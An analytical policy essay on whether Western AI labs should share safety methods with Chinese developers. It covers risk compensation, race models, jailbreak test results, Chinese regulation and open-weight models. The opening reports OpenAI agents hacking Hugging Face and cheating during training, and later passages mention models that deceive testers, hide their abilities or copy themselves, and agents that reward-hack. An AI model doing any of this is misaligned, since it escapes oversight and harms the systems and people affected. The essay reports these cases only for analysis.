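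These details come mostly from OpenAI. The research groups METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of what happened in May and June, including the changes during training.

AI monitoring did help afterwards. OpenAI traced much of the cheating by using AI monitors to read the reasoning its agents had written down while they worked. But its engineers had tuned the monitors with hindsight, so the result is weaker evidence about whether they would have caught the agents in time. OpenAI now uses more computing power for such monitoring and isolates its sandboxes more strictly.

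Western methods therefore seem to reduce some faults in ordinary use, as they did with InstructGPT, without making the most capable agents safe. Sheehan writes that leading scientists in both countries don't know how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful, and that future advances in safety may well come from China. The methods a Western lab could offer now can be worth having, but because they solve only part of the problem, it is harder to be sure that sharing them would lower the total risk.

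### Seatbelts and brakes

People often take more risks when a safety measure makes each risk smaller, which economists call risk compensation. This is the objection to sharing safety methods with a rival, and RAND warns that sharing "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously".

Suppose a power company considers letting an AI model control part of its network, but decides against it because the model makes a serious mistake once in every thousand decisions. A Western lab then shares a training method that cuts the rate to once in two thousand, which is low enough that the company installs the model. The method has made the model safer, but the network will now have some AI accidents, where before it had none.

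RAND sees three ways in which better safety methods in China could hurt the United States. China might become a more formidable competitor, which is a loss of relative American power and a separate matter from accidents. Its army might adopt AI that is slightly safer but still unreliable, and a mistake might then start a crisis. Or civilian systems might have accidents large enough to affect other countries. RAND notes that American officials had a similar fear about giving Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons, because better control might have encouraged it to keep them closer to ready for use.

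RAND does not measure how much more people use AI when it becomes safer, and the effect could be small where companies would install the AI anyway. It also acknowledges that the non-technical talks it prefers could increase AI use too. This seems right, because a well-run system for reporting accidents might reassure a power company as much as a better training method would. Limiting talks to non-technical subjects does more to protect American know-how than to prevent risk compensation.

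### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how these effects combine. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration, since nobody has good estimates of them. Suppose that Chinese AI systems have some yearly chance r of causing a serious accident that harms other countries. A shared method cuts the risk of each use by a fraction s. Because the systems seem safer, people increase their risky uses by a fraction d. The method also makes the models more capable, which adds a further risk c. If the risk is small and grows in proportion to use, the change in yearly risk is:

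r[(1 − s)(1 + d) − 1] + c

Suppose the yearly risk is 4 per cent, a shared safety method cuts the risk from a given use by 25 per cent, and risky use grows by 10 per cent. The yearly risk then falls to 3.3 per cent (4 × 0.75 × 1.10), before counting any gain in capability. Sharing therefore lowers the risk unless the capability gain adds 0.7 percentage points or more. If risky use grows by 33 per cent instead, the risk stays at almost exactly 4 per cent, even if the method adds nothing to capability.

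The table gives the largest value of c, in percentage points, at which sharing still helps when r is 4 per cent.

| Cut in risk per use | Risky use stays the same | Risky use grows by 10% | Risky use grows by 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.04 | None: the risk rises by 0.79 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.70 | About zero |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.34 |

If a safety method cuts the risk of each use by a fraction s, the benefit is cancelled when use grows by s/(1 − s). That is 11 per cent growth for a method that cuts the risk by 10 per cent, 33 per cent for one that cuts it by 25 per cent, and 100 per cent for one that cuts it by half. The weaker the method, the more easily its benefit is lost if people respond by using AI more freely.

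Sheehan wrote in July 2026 that Americans would probably want even adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. The 25 per cent corresponds roughly to s, but c measures danger, and nobody knows how much danger a 2 per cent gain in capability adds. If risky use grew by 10 per cent, sharing would be a mistake only if the extra capability added 0.7 points of yearly risk, about a sixth of the original danger. This seems unlikely for most methods, so Sheehan's example would pass this test.

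However, his test leaves out d unless "25 per cent safer", which he doesn't define, already allows for changes in how people use the model. Technical tests can estimate the fall in errors per use, but not how many more companies will buy the model or what they will trust it to do.

The value of d probably varies by method. Preference fine-tuning made GPT-3 much more useful to customers, so similar methods could increase use a great deal. Refusal training often makes an assistant more annoying and might reduce use. If d were −5 per cent in the example, the yearly risk would fall by 1.15 points instead of 0.7. The methods that add least to capability may therefore cause the least risk compensation, at least among ordinary customers. A military might still use a model more if safety training made it obey orders more reliably.

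### Models of technology races

In the example, only China's behaviour changes. In a race, each side also responds to the other, and several researchers have modelled these responses mathematically.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. If the winner's precautions are 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds losing.

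The simplest case is one in which no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. If a team trims its precautions slightly, it becomes more likely to win, but in the cases where it would have won anyway, its AI becomes more dangerous. Balancing the two gives the precautions that each team takes when none can do better by changing its own choice alone:

precautions = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

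Here n is the number of teams and μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. With two teams and both μ and e at 1, each team's level of precaution is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Reducing e to 0.5 lowers that chance to zero, while increasing the number of teams to five, with e still at 1, raises it to 80 per cent.

The risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about each other. If both teams in the two-team example know each other's skill, the formulas give a 67 per cent chance of disaster when e is 1 and 42 per cent when e is 0.5. The leader knows when its rival is close behind, and then cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

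In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team already knows how to be perfectly safe and only the race stops it, so sharing safety knowledge would change nothing directly. They mention sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to reduce enmity. On their assumptions, then, sharing helps if it makes rivals mind each other's success less, and it can hurt if the contact reveals how close the race is. This qualifies Sheehan's hope that talks will reassure each side by letting it see what the other is doing. He mainly wants the two countries to learn about each other's safeguards, whereas the danger in the model comes from learning about each other's abilities. It may be difficult, however, to discuss one without revealing something about the other. In a later and less gloomy model, presented in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager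 (2023) find that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, comes closer to the question of sharing because safety knowledge matters in its model. Two states learn about a dangerous technology in steps. At each point, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. The researchers assume that a disaster is worse for each state than losing, and look at the least dangerous way the states could reasonably behave.

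In one example, enmity is low and one state is a step ahead of the other. If each use of the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster below about 17 per cent, both states use it at every opportunity. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind waits. Above 20 per cent, the leader waits too, and if the other state catches up, both use only the weaker version.

Now suppose that safety research cuts the risk per use from 21 per cent to 16. Both states switch from waiting to using their most powerful versions, and in this example the overall chance of a disaster before the race ends rises from roughly 4 per cent to roughly 17. Further safety improvements would lower that chance, but it would take a much bigger advance to bring it back to roughly 4 per cent.

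When states are more hostile to each other, they are willing to use the dangerous version even at greater risk. Because they are already less cautious, safety research has less effect on their caution and is more likely to reduce the total danger. Stafford and colleagues conclude that sharing safety knowledge helps when states would deploy their riskiest technology anyway, and can backfire when they are holding back. Their example of holding back is fully autonomous weapons, which the major powers have avoided partly for fear of mistakes. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a method until it reduces the risk substantially.

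The most useful distinction for deciding what to share may be whether a method would lead to much more use of AI. Companies already sell chatbots in large numbers, so a method that stops chatbots from giving instructions for a nerve agent probably wouldn't increase their use much. A method that made AI reliable enough to choose military targets could lead a government to use it for targeting when it otherwise wouldn't. The model makes a simplifying assumption that matters here, which is that a safety improvement reaches both states at once. A Western lab that helped a Chinese developer would usually have the method already, so the lab's own behaviour might change little.

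The same draft has a result more favourable to helping a country that is behind. In the draft's model, knowledge makes a state both safer and more capable, much like a dual-use method. If enmity is high and the state that is behind has a decent chance of winning with its poorer technology, it will gamble on using that technology early. Helping it catch up then reduces the risk, because it can get the same performance more safely. But if it is so far behind that it has given up, help can turn it into a reckless competitor. The researchers warn against treating this as general advice and think that reducing enmity may work better than adjusting the gap between the states.

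An experiment gives some support to the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing a simulated race chose unsafe development more often, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. They were playing a simple game, not running a country or a company, so the result is evidence more about the logic of AI race models than about how Beijing would act.

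*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, asks whether sharing could persuade a rival to leave the race. In its model, two states do research that brings small benefits and may eventually produce a breakthrough that gives one of them a lasting advantage. Research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. The leader can offer to share an older discovery each time it makes a new one if the other state stops its own research. If either breaks the deal, the race resumes for good. The arrangement resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons could expect help with civilian nuclear power.

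The deal reduces accidents because only one state experiments, and the researchers assume that the other can use the leader's tested discoveries without any risk. Whether both states would accept often depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one of their numerical examples, the deal holds when the lead is two discoveries. When it is one, the state that is behind would rather try to win. When it is three or more, the leader worries too little about losing to keep its promise. The deal can sometimes survive even when one side can't check what the other is doing. It can also work where paying the rival to stop would fail, because a rival that receives knowledge stays close enough to start racing again if the leader cheats.

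This arrangement is more demanding than what anyone proposing to share alignment techniques has in mind. The draft doesn't model spending on safety. The shared knowledge is valuable mostly because it makes the recipient more capable, and the recipient gives something up in return. Sheehan opposes such bargaining, at least where China would offer to do more on safety in exchange for looser chip controls, because he thinks safety work done as a reluctant concession won't succeed. If Western labs share methods and ask for nothing, a Chinese developer may avoid repeating some of their accidents, but it will have no new reason to slow down.

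## Do Chinese developers lack the methods or the incentive to use them?

Whether a Chinese developer would use a shared method depends on why its models are now less safe than the best American ones. If its engineers don't know how to make them safer, teaching would help, but if they know how and have little reason to do it, help from a Western lab would probably change nothing.

### How large is the gap?

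Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that counted the Track II dialogues, publishes a yearly report on AI safety in China. The 2026 edition found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any model release over the past year, according to Thorbecke's Bloomberg column *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026). *Nathan Goes to China*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about a two-week visit in July 2026, adds that even those five don't do so for every new model. At least half of the ten therefore do some testing, and the true share could be higher because others may test without publishing.

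Concordia also runs its own tests of 47 models from several countries, covering cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control, and gives each model a capability score and a safety score. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab, argued in 2024 that capability and safety should rise together, along a "45-degree line" on a chart. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, reports that closed models, which are mostly American, sit on or slightly above that line, while open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, tend to fall below it. Because the two groups differ in both openness and nationality, the chart can't show which accounts for the gap.

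In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing agency in the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that when testers used published jailbreaks, the DeepSeek models gave detailed harmful answers in 95 to 100 per cent of tests, against 5 to 12 per cent for the American models. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, gives slightly different figures, 94 per cent for the DeepSeek model R1-0528 and 8 per cent for comparable American systems. It also reports that R1-0528 accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models.

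CAISI has a stake in the comparison, because it describes advancing American leadership in AI as part of its work. It also ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so its tests left out any filter that DeepSeek adds to its public service. A later study has weakened this second objection somewhat. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro through the company's official interface and got past its safeguards 98 to 100 per cent of the time, although the model had refused every harmful request made directly. They did not test a Western model for comparison.

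The *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts, one of them based in Beijing, graded nine companies in six areas. The overall score is an average on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and a D is worth 1. The table shows four of the six areas.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
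|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

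The three Chinese companies average 0.74, and the three weakest Western ones average 0.77. Almost all of the Western lead therefore comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Labenz reached much the same view after his visit, though he credits mainly OpenAI and Anthropic. (Anthropic sponsored the episode.)

The Chinese companies got their best grades for current harms, the area that relies most on how models behave in standard tests. Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta there. All three Chinese companies failed risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside review. But the experts worked mostly from public information, and the Future of Life Institute admits it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

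### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a Chinese model gives someone useful help with a cyberattack. If the problem is a lack of know-how, its engineers tried to prevent this and failed. In that case, we should see Chinese companies work hard on safety, get poor results, and improve soon after learning better methods.

If the problem is incentive, the engineers could have prevented a model's failure with a published method, but nobody with power over the release wanted to pay for the work or wait for it. Cheap, well-known methods would then go unused, while the same company would do well on whatever its regulator or customers check.

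A lack of incentive can become a lack of methods over time. A company with no reason to test whether its models provide help with pathogens won't hire people who can run such tests, and after a few years it will lack the know-how. Teaching its staff would close the gap for a while, but the company would still have no reason to maintain the skill.

### What Chinese researchers already know how to do

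Chinese work on alignment includes some methods that Western researchers have borrowed. A team at Peking University published Safe RLHF in 2023. In ordinary RLHF, one score covers everything that people like about an answer, so a very helpful answer can make up for a harmful one. The Peking team asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately and trained two scoring models, a reward r for helpfulness and a cost c for harm. Training then looks for the model that does best on this problem:

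maximise E( r(x, y) ) subject to E( c(x, y) ) ≤ 0

A cost above zero means a harmful answer, so the condition requires answers to be harmless on average. In practice, the training maximises r − λc, where λ sets how heavily harm is penalised. λ rises when the model's answers are too harmful on average and falls when they are safe enough, which lets the training focus more on usefulness. The team tried the method on a 7-billion-parameter model and reported that it became both more helpful and less harmful. They also released their code and data, so any Chinese company could have used them for free.

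DeepSeek's best-known contribution is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which it introduced in a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. GRPO changes the last step of RLHF, in which an algorithm adjusts the model so that its scores rise. The algorithm needs to know whether an answer is better than usual for that prompt, and the standard method trains a second large network to estimate what is usual. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares each one with the rest:

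advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four answers score 2, 4, 4 and 6, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. The best answer gets an advantage of about 1.4, the worst gets −1.4 and the other two get zero. Training then makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely. Doing without the second network saves a lot of memory, which helps a company with few chips. Western open-source training software now includes the method. Developers use it mainly to improve reasoning, so it is stronger evidence of skill at reinforcement learning than of concern for safety, but a company that can invent it doesn't need American help to understand how RLHF works.

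Chinese research on the safety of advanced models has grown quickly too. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), an earlier edition of Concordia's report, counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month. Labenz, citing Concordia's database, puts the figure for mid-2026 at 50 to 60. He loosely estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce 50 to a few hundred a month. Many of the Chinese papers cover much the same subjects as Western ones, including models that copy themselves and models that behave differently when they notice a test. At the opening of a safety research centre at Tsinghua University, which Labenz attended, speakers named two Western centres they hoped to emulate.

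He also heard of a large Chinese technology company whose AI agent reads American discussion of AI safety and writes a daily report on it. New Western ideas, if published, evidently reach Chinese companies fast.

However, most of this research happens in universities and state-backed laboratories, while companies decide what goes into the products. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* describes a July 2025 test in which the Shanghai AI Lab checked 18 language models for seven kinds of severe risk. The lab found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs that several would strategically deceive people. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the evaluations built on global best practice. This fits the know-how explanation fairly well, since the lab took up testing methods once they were available. But the lab doesn't depend on selling a chatbot, and the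 state rewards it for this kind of work, so its incentives differ from DeepSeek's.

A shortage of chips could also limit companies' safety work. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* includes safety evaluation among the uses for which Chinese developers have limited access to the best chips. The shortage is a poor excuse for weak refusals, since InstructGPT's fine-tuning took little computing. It is a better excuse for skipping tests of agents, which may have to work through many long tasks, but a company that skips them is still choosing to use its scarce chips for something else.

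### What the regulator checks

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration, which has its own list of checks. According to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, a national standard that took effect in November 2025 requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. The standard names 31 main risks. Some would be familiar to a Western lab, but violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first.

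To see the results, the group asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Sample questions linked to the standard treat that subject as a threat to national unity. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models gave stock replies about the government's care for all ethnic groups. Alibaba's named some programmes and added praise for the government.

The DeepSeek model was R1-0528, the same one on which 94 per cent of CAISI's jailbreaks worked. The China Media Project reached it through an outside provider, so the reply probably came from the model rather than a filter in DeepSeek's app. The comparison is rough, because a plain question is much easier to deflect than a prompt built to defeat refusals. But DeepSeek evidently could train a model to avoid a subject when its regulator wanted that.

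Labenz says that in 2023 Chinese authorities kept companies from launching chatbots for about six months while officials wrote the rules, and that companies now deal with the Cyberspace Administration weekly and sometimes daily. Sheehan thinks China has built its system of registration and testing without dramatically slowing innovation. If so, Beijing could probably get safer models by asking for them, and the models' weak safeguards against misuse for weapons and hacking partly reflect what it has chosen to ask for.

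Beijing has begun to ask for more. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, reports that China has banned virtual partners and family members for children, and that one of its main standards bodies has published a 90-page study of AI agents. The same body's priorities for 2026 include agent safety and "AI safety guardrails", according to the newsletter. Beijing has been slower to act on the most extreme dangers. Another issue reports that a major state-affiliated think tank recently ranked loss of control of very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely soon. By September 2026, however, the newsletter had reported that the AI regulator flagged loss of control and the biological risks of AI.

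This shift may eventually help settle the argument. If the Cyberspace Administration adds tests for help with pathogens to its filing process and companies pass them within a few months, they had lacked the incentive rather than the methods. Repeated failure despite trying would mean the opposite.

### What the companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments that included testing their models. The industry renewed the commitments in July 2025 and added slightly more on severe risks, but DeepSeek was absent from the second round, according to AI Frontiers. AI Safety in China reports that 13 companies have also made a pledge on agents.

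Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had already promised more at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It joined OpenAI, Google and others in pledging to publish a framework defining which risks it would find intolerable and what it would do as its models approached them. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had kept this promise, though it called compliance patchy everywhere. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still recorded no published framework from Z.ai.

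Z.ai had frameworks it could copy. The Western ones are public, and the Shanghai AI Lab, working with Concordia, published a Chinese one in 2025. AI45Lab, a group at the lab, has since updated it, and it covers dangers such as a model that hides its abilities during tests or copies itself. Writing such a framework takes few resources, so Z.ai's lack of one looks like a matter of incentives.

The people Labenz met suggested a more sympathetic reason, which is that the government sets standards in China and a company that published its own might seem to be overstepping. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were harsher, calling this deference "complete passivity" as a strategy for very advanced AI. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause if their models became too dangerous.

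Z.ai has become more open in other ways. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited it with sharing more about how it assesses risk, and in 2026 Z.ai answered a questionnaire that xAI ignored. Z.ai may care what outsiders think of it but see little benefit in a formal framework.

### Competition and open weights

Labenz heard mixed reports about how much the companies care, though larger ones seemed to care more. Alibaba, Tencent and Ant Group have profitable businesses and much to lose if they anger the government. Start-ups are racing to catch up and do less safety work. Labenz compares the start-ups to Meta a few years ago, when its engineers could tell themselves that stronger American models had been public for a year and any disaster would already have happened.

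That excuse gets weaker as the gap narrows. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, it estimated that the best American models led the best Chinese ones by roughly eight months. In July, within a day of its release, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 displaced Anthropic's most advanced model at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

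Moonshot put K3's weights online eleven days after announcing the model. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, explains the commercial logic: a company gives the model away, sells services around it, and gains customers who depend on it. According to the notes for a Trivium China Podcast episode with Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the consultancy Trivium, roughly 70 per cent of derivative models on Hugging Face descend from Chinese models. To compete for these customers, a company needs a model that is cheap, capable and easy to adapt. Few customers will choose a model because it is harder to jailbreak, and some may prefer one that refuses less.

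The companies do some safety work. In autumn 2026 Concordia AI reported curbs on Kimi's help with cyberattacks, a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking by its agents. The incentive explanation predicts DeepSeek's work, because an agent that cheats on its tasks is a bad product. The curbs on help with cyberattacks are harder to explain by sales alone and may reflect pressure from officials.

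Concordia's earlier measurements support the same conclusion. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers models released up to late 2025, found that risk scores for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then declined, while those of the GPT and Claude families stayed low. By this measure, the Chinese models became safer without any known help from a Western lab. The improvement may not have lasted. According to an August 2026 update from Concordia AI, risk indices have risen severalfold, though some of the rise may come from harder tests, since a new version of the testing platform had just come out.

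### The know-how that papers leave out

The incentive explanation is strongest for training methods. Constitutional AI, RLHF and direct preference optimisation are all published, and DeepSeek has used Constitutional AI. V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request, so DeepSeek knows how to train refusals. But it still had a weakness that attackers had published for an earlier DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's engineers could have found that weakness on social media and trained against it. Struppek and colleagues write that updates to the safeguards, "if any", had failed to fix it, so DeepSeek may have tried.

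Making refusals hold up against determined attackers is harder. Labenz reports that Google's and xAI's models are also easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Neither Google nor xAI lacks money or talent. OpenAI and Anthropic may know something the others don't, or may just spend more on the problem.

The know-how explanation seems strongest for dangerous-capability testing. A laboratory can report in a paper that it measured how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen, but it can't easily convey how to recruit the novices, which harmless organism to substitute for the dangerous one, or how to get the model to perform at its best so that the test doesn't underestimate it. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* argues that China lacks the technical infrastructure to measure catastrophic risks, and recommends that the two countries discuss how to run such studies safely without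 revealing how experts get dangerous help out of a model. The F grades for risk assessment are consistent with a lack of know-how, but also with companies never having tried.

Chinese testing capacity is growing outside the companies. In 2026 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, invited Chinese companies to register for a new round of safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. State testers may be better partners than DeepSeek for an exchange about methods, because they want testing skills and have some influence over companies that don't.

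Organising a safety team takes another kind of knowledge, which people mostly learn on the job. Someone must decide who tests a model, whom the testers report to, and whether they can delay a launch that sales staff have already announced. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has been working on this. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) says the new department has the same rank as the company's main AI and consumer divisions and is led by a former TikTok executive who handled platform responsibility. The department grew out of a team that supplies and cleans training data, and the work the article lists is still mostly about data. It is unclear whether its head can stop a release, and outsiders can't teach a company to want its safety head to have that power.

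Western companies would also be teaching something they haven't mastered, as OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack showed. An honest account of that failure might be more useful to ByteDance than another paper on refusals.

### Why safety training does little for open weights

Most leading Chinese developers publish at least some of their models' weights, which limits what any shared refusal method can do. Preference fine-tuning teaches a model when to refuse but usually leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Adding refusals takes little computing, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again until it stops refusing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that released models can't be recalled. Struppek and colleagues note that the developer also can't repair copies people have already downloaded. A company that keeps its weights private, by contrast, can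 fix a weakness for every user at once.

If Anthropic taught DeepSeek its best method for training models to refuse questions about nerve agents, the method would protect people who use DeepSeek's own service but would hardly slow a competent group that had downloaded the model and wanted the answer. The same limit applies to open-weight models from American companies.

Labenz met people in China who think this worry is overstated. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many to run on a laptop, so most people will use it through a company's service. That company can add its own filters, and Chinese law regulates the service. This argument is fair for a distressed person who asks a chatbot for help with self-harm, but much weaker for a criminal group that can afford to rent the hardware and run the model itself.

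Chinese officials also believe they could remove a dangerous model from their own internet by pressing cloud providers to drop it, and Labenz thinks they may be right. No other government has that power, and a model withdrawn in China would remain available everywhere else. Beijing therefore has less reason to worry about a bad release than its neighbours do, at least until the harm spreads back to China.

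The limit applies mainly to deliberate misuse. A business that downloads a model for customer service doesn't want to remove the training that stops the model from breaking into other people's websites. Methods that keep agents within their instructions could therefore survive in open-weight models much better than refusals do. A customer could still weaken their effect by accident, for instance by training its copy to finish more tasks and rewarding it for getting past obstacles.

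Some methods remove the dangerous knowledge itself, and these hold up better because a downloader must teach the model something it no longer contains. Chinese researchers are working on several. An issue of AI Safety in China lists papers on making models forget harmful data and on defending them against malicious fine-tuning. Labenz saw a talk in Shanghai on models built from many "experts", parts that switch on for different inputs. The researchers hoped to gather dangerous knowledge into a few experts and then remove them, much as an American group working with Anthropic had proposed. He could find no written version of the work, so outsiders can't yet judge how well it works.

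Thorough testing is most useful before a model's release, when the developer can still keep the weights private or publish them in stages, as Z.ai seems to have done with GLM-5.3. Beijing may move in this direction. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* suggests that officials may introduce rules that vary with a model's risk.

### The help that each explanation recommends

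If Chinese developers lack know-how, Western labs should teach them what papers leave out. The most valuable subjects would be how to design a dangerous-capability test, how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, and how a safety team gets its warnings heard. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* would also include safeguards outside the model, such as content filters and limits on what an agent may do, because engineers can discuss these without revealing how they built the model. Training recipes would be the lowest priority, since Chinese companies already have them.

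If Chinese developers lack the incentive to use alignment techniques, teaching the techniques will matter less than giving companies a reason to use them. Thorbecke thinks Beijing should demand more from its own industry before it tries to set global rules, and that investors should also press for better safety practices. Public rankings of how well models withstand attacks could help if buyers look at them. Officials may care more about evidence of accidents, and they can require safety tests before a product launches. Western governments could also require these tests for any model that a hospital or power company uses, whichever country it comes from.

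The evidence suggests that weak incentives better explain Chinese developers' shortcomings on refusals and published frameworks, while a lack of know-how plays a larger part in testing for the gravest dangers. Help with testing is also the least undermined by open weights, because testing comes before release. This help still depends on somebody in the company or the government who will act on a bad result. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou Bowen, who chairs a new Chinese working group on AI safety standards, has suggested that countries explore recognising one another's test results. This would improve both know-how and incentives, because testers would have to compare methods in detail before they could trust each other's results, and a Chinese company that passed at home would have an easier time selling abroad.

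## Would sharing erode a Western lead or strengthen the Chinese state?

Even help with testing, which Chinese developers seem to need most, would face opposition in Washington. VOA reports that President Trump does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China. In written testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Yusuf Mahmood called China's ways of taking American AI "inherently escalatory" and urged the government to act before they get worse. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) treats Chinese developers as free riders. These critics focus more on chips and copying than on alignment techniques, but the same worries would apply to a lab that offered DeepSeek its safety methods.

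### How much are a few months worth?

RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will eventually find most of the technical secrets that American researchers find. But it argues that a lead of "even just months" could still matter, especially if progress at the leading labs becomes much faster.

A lead of a few months is a larger gap when progress is faster. Suppose, for illustration, that American models are four months ahead. If AI systems took over much of the research and made it five times as fast, those four months would contain twenty months of progress at the old pace, and the Chinese labs would be that far behind until their own research sped up.

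A lead of a few months can also be useful at today's pace. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that it gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses with the best closed models before models with similar hacking skills become available to anyone without safeguards. A lead is also valuable because, in Armstrong and colleagues' version of the racing model, a leader who knows that a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions. A wide lead lets the leader be cautious with less risk of being overtaken, but the leader still has to choose caution, and the leading American companies have weakened their promises to pause.

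Estimates of the lead vary with what researchers measure.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best open-weight and closed models on an index of general capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and earlier closed models on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and earlier closed models on an index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
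| CAISI, 2026 | The best Chinese and American models | About 8 months |

Only CAISI compares the two countries directly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same comparison because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. On its general index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored about 159. The margins of error overlap. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average lag of three months, so there is no sign in this index that the gap is closing.

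AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* reports a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months AISI found in 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the testers think would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind, and it does not claim that either result applies beyond hacking.

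It also warns that open-weight models may not match the large jumps in hacking ability that two American models made in April 2026. A later test of Kimi K3 seems to support this warning. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the leading American models at exploiting known flaws in Google's Chrome browser. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's four-month gap, the true gap would be close to CAISI's eight months.

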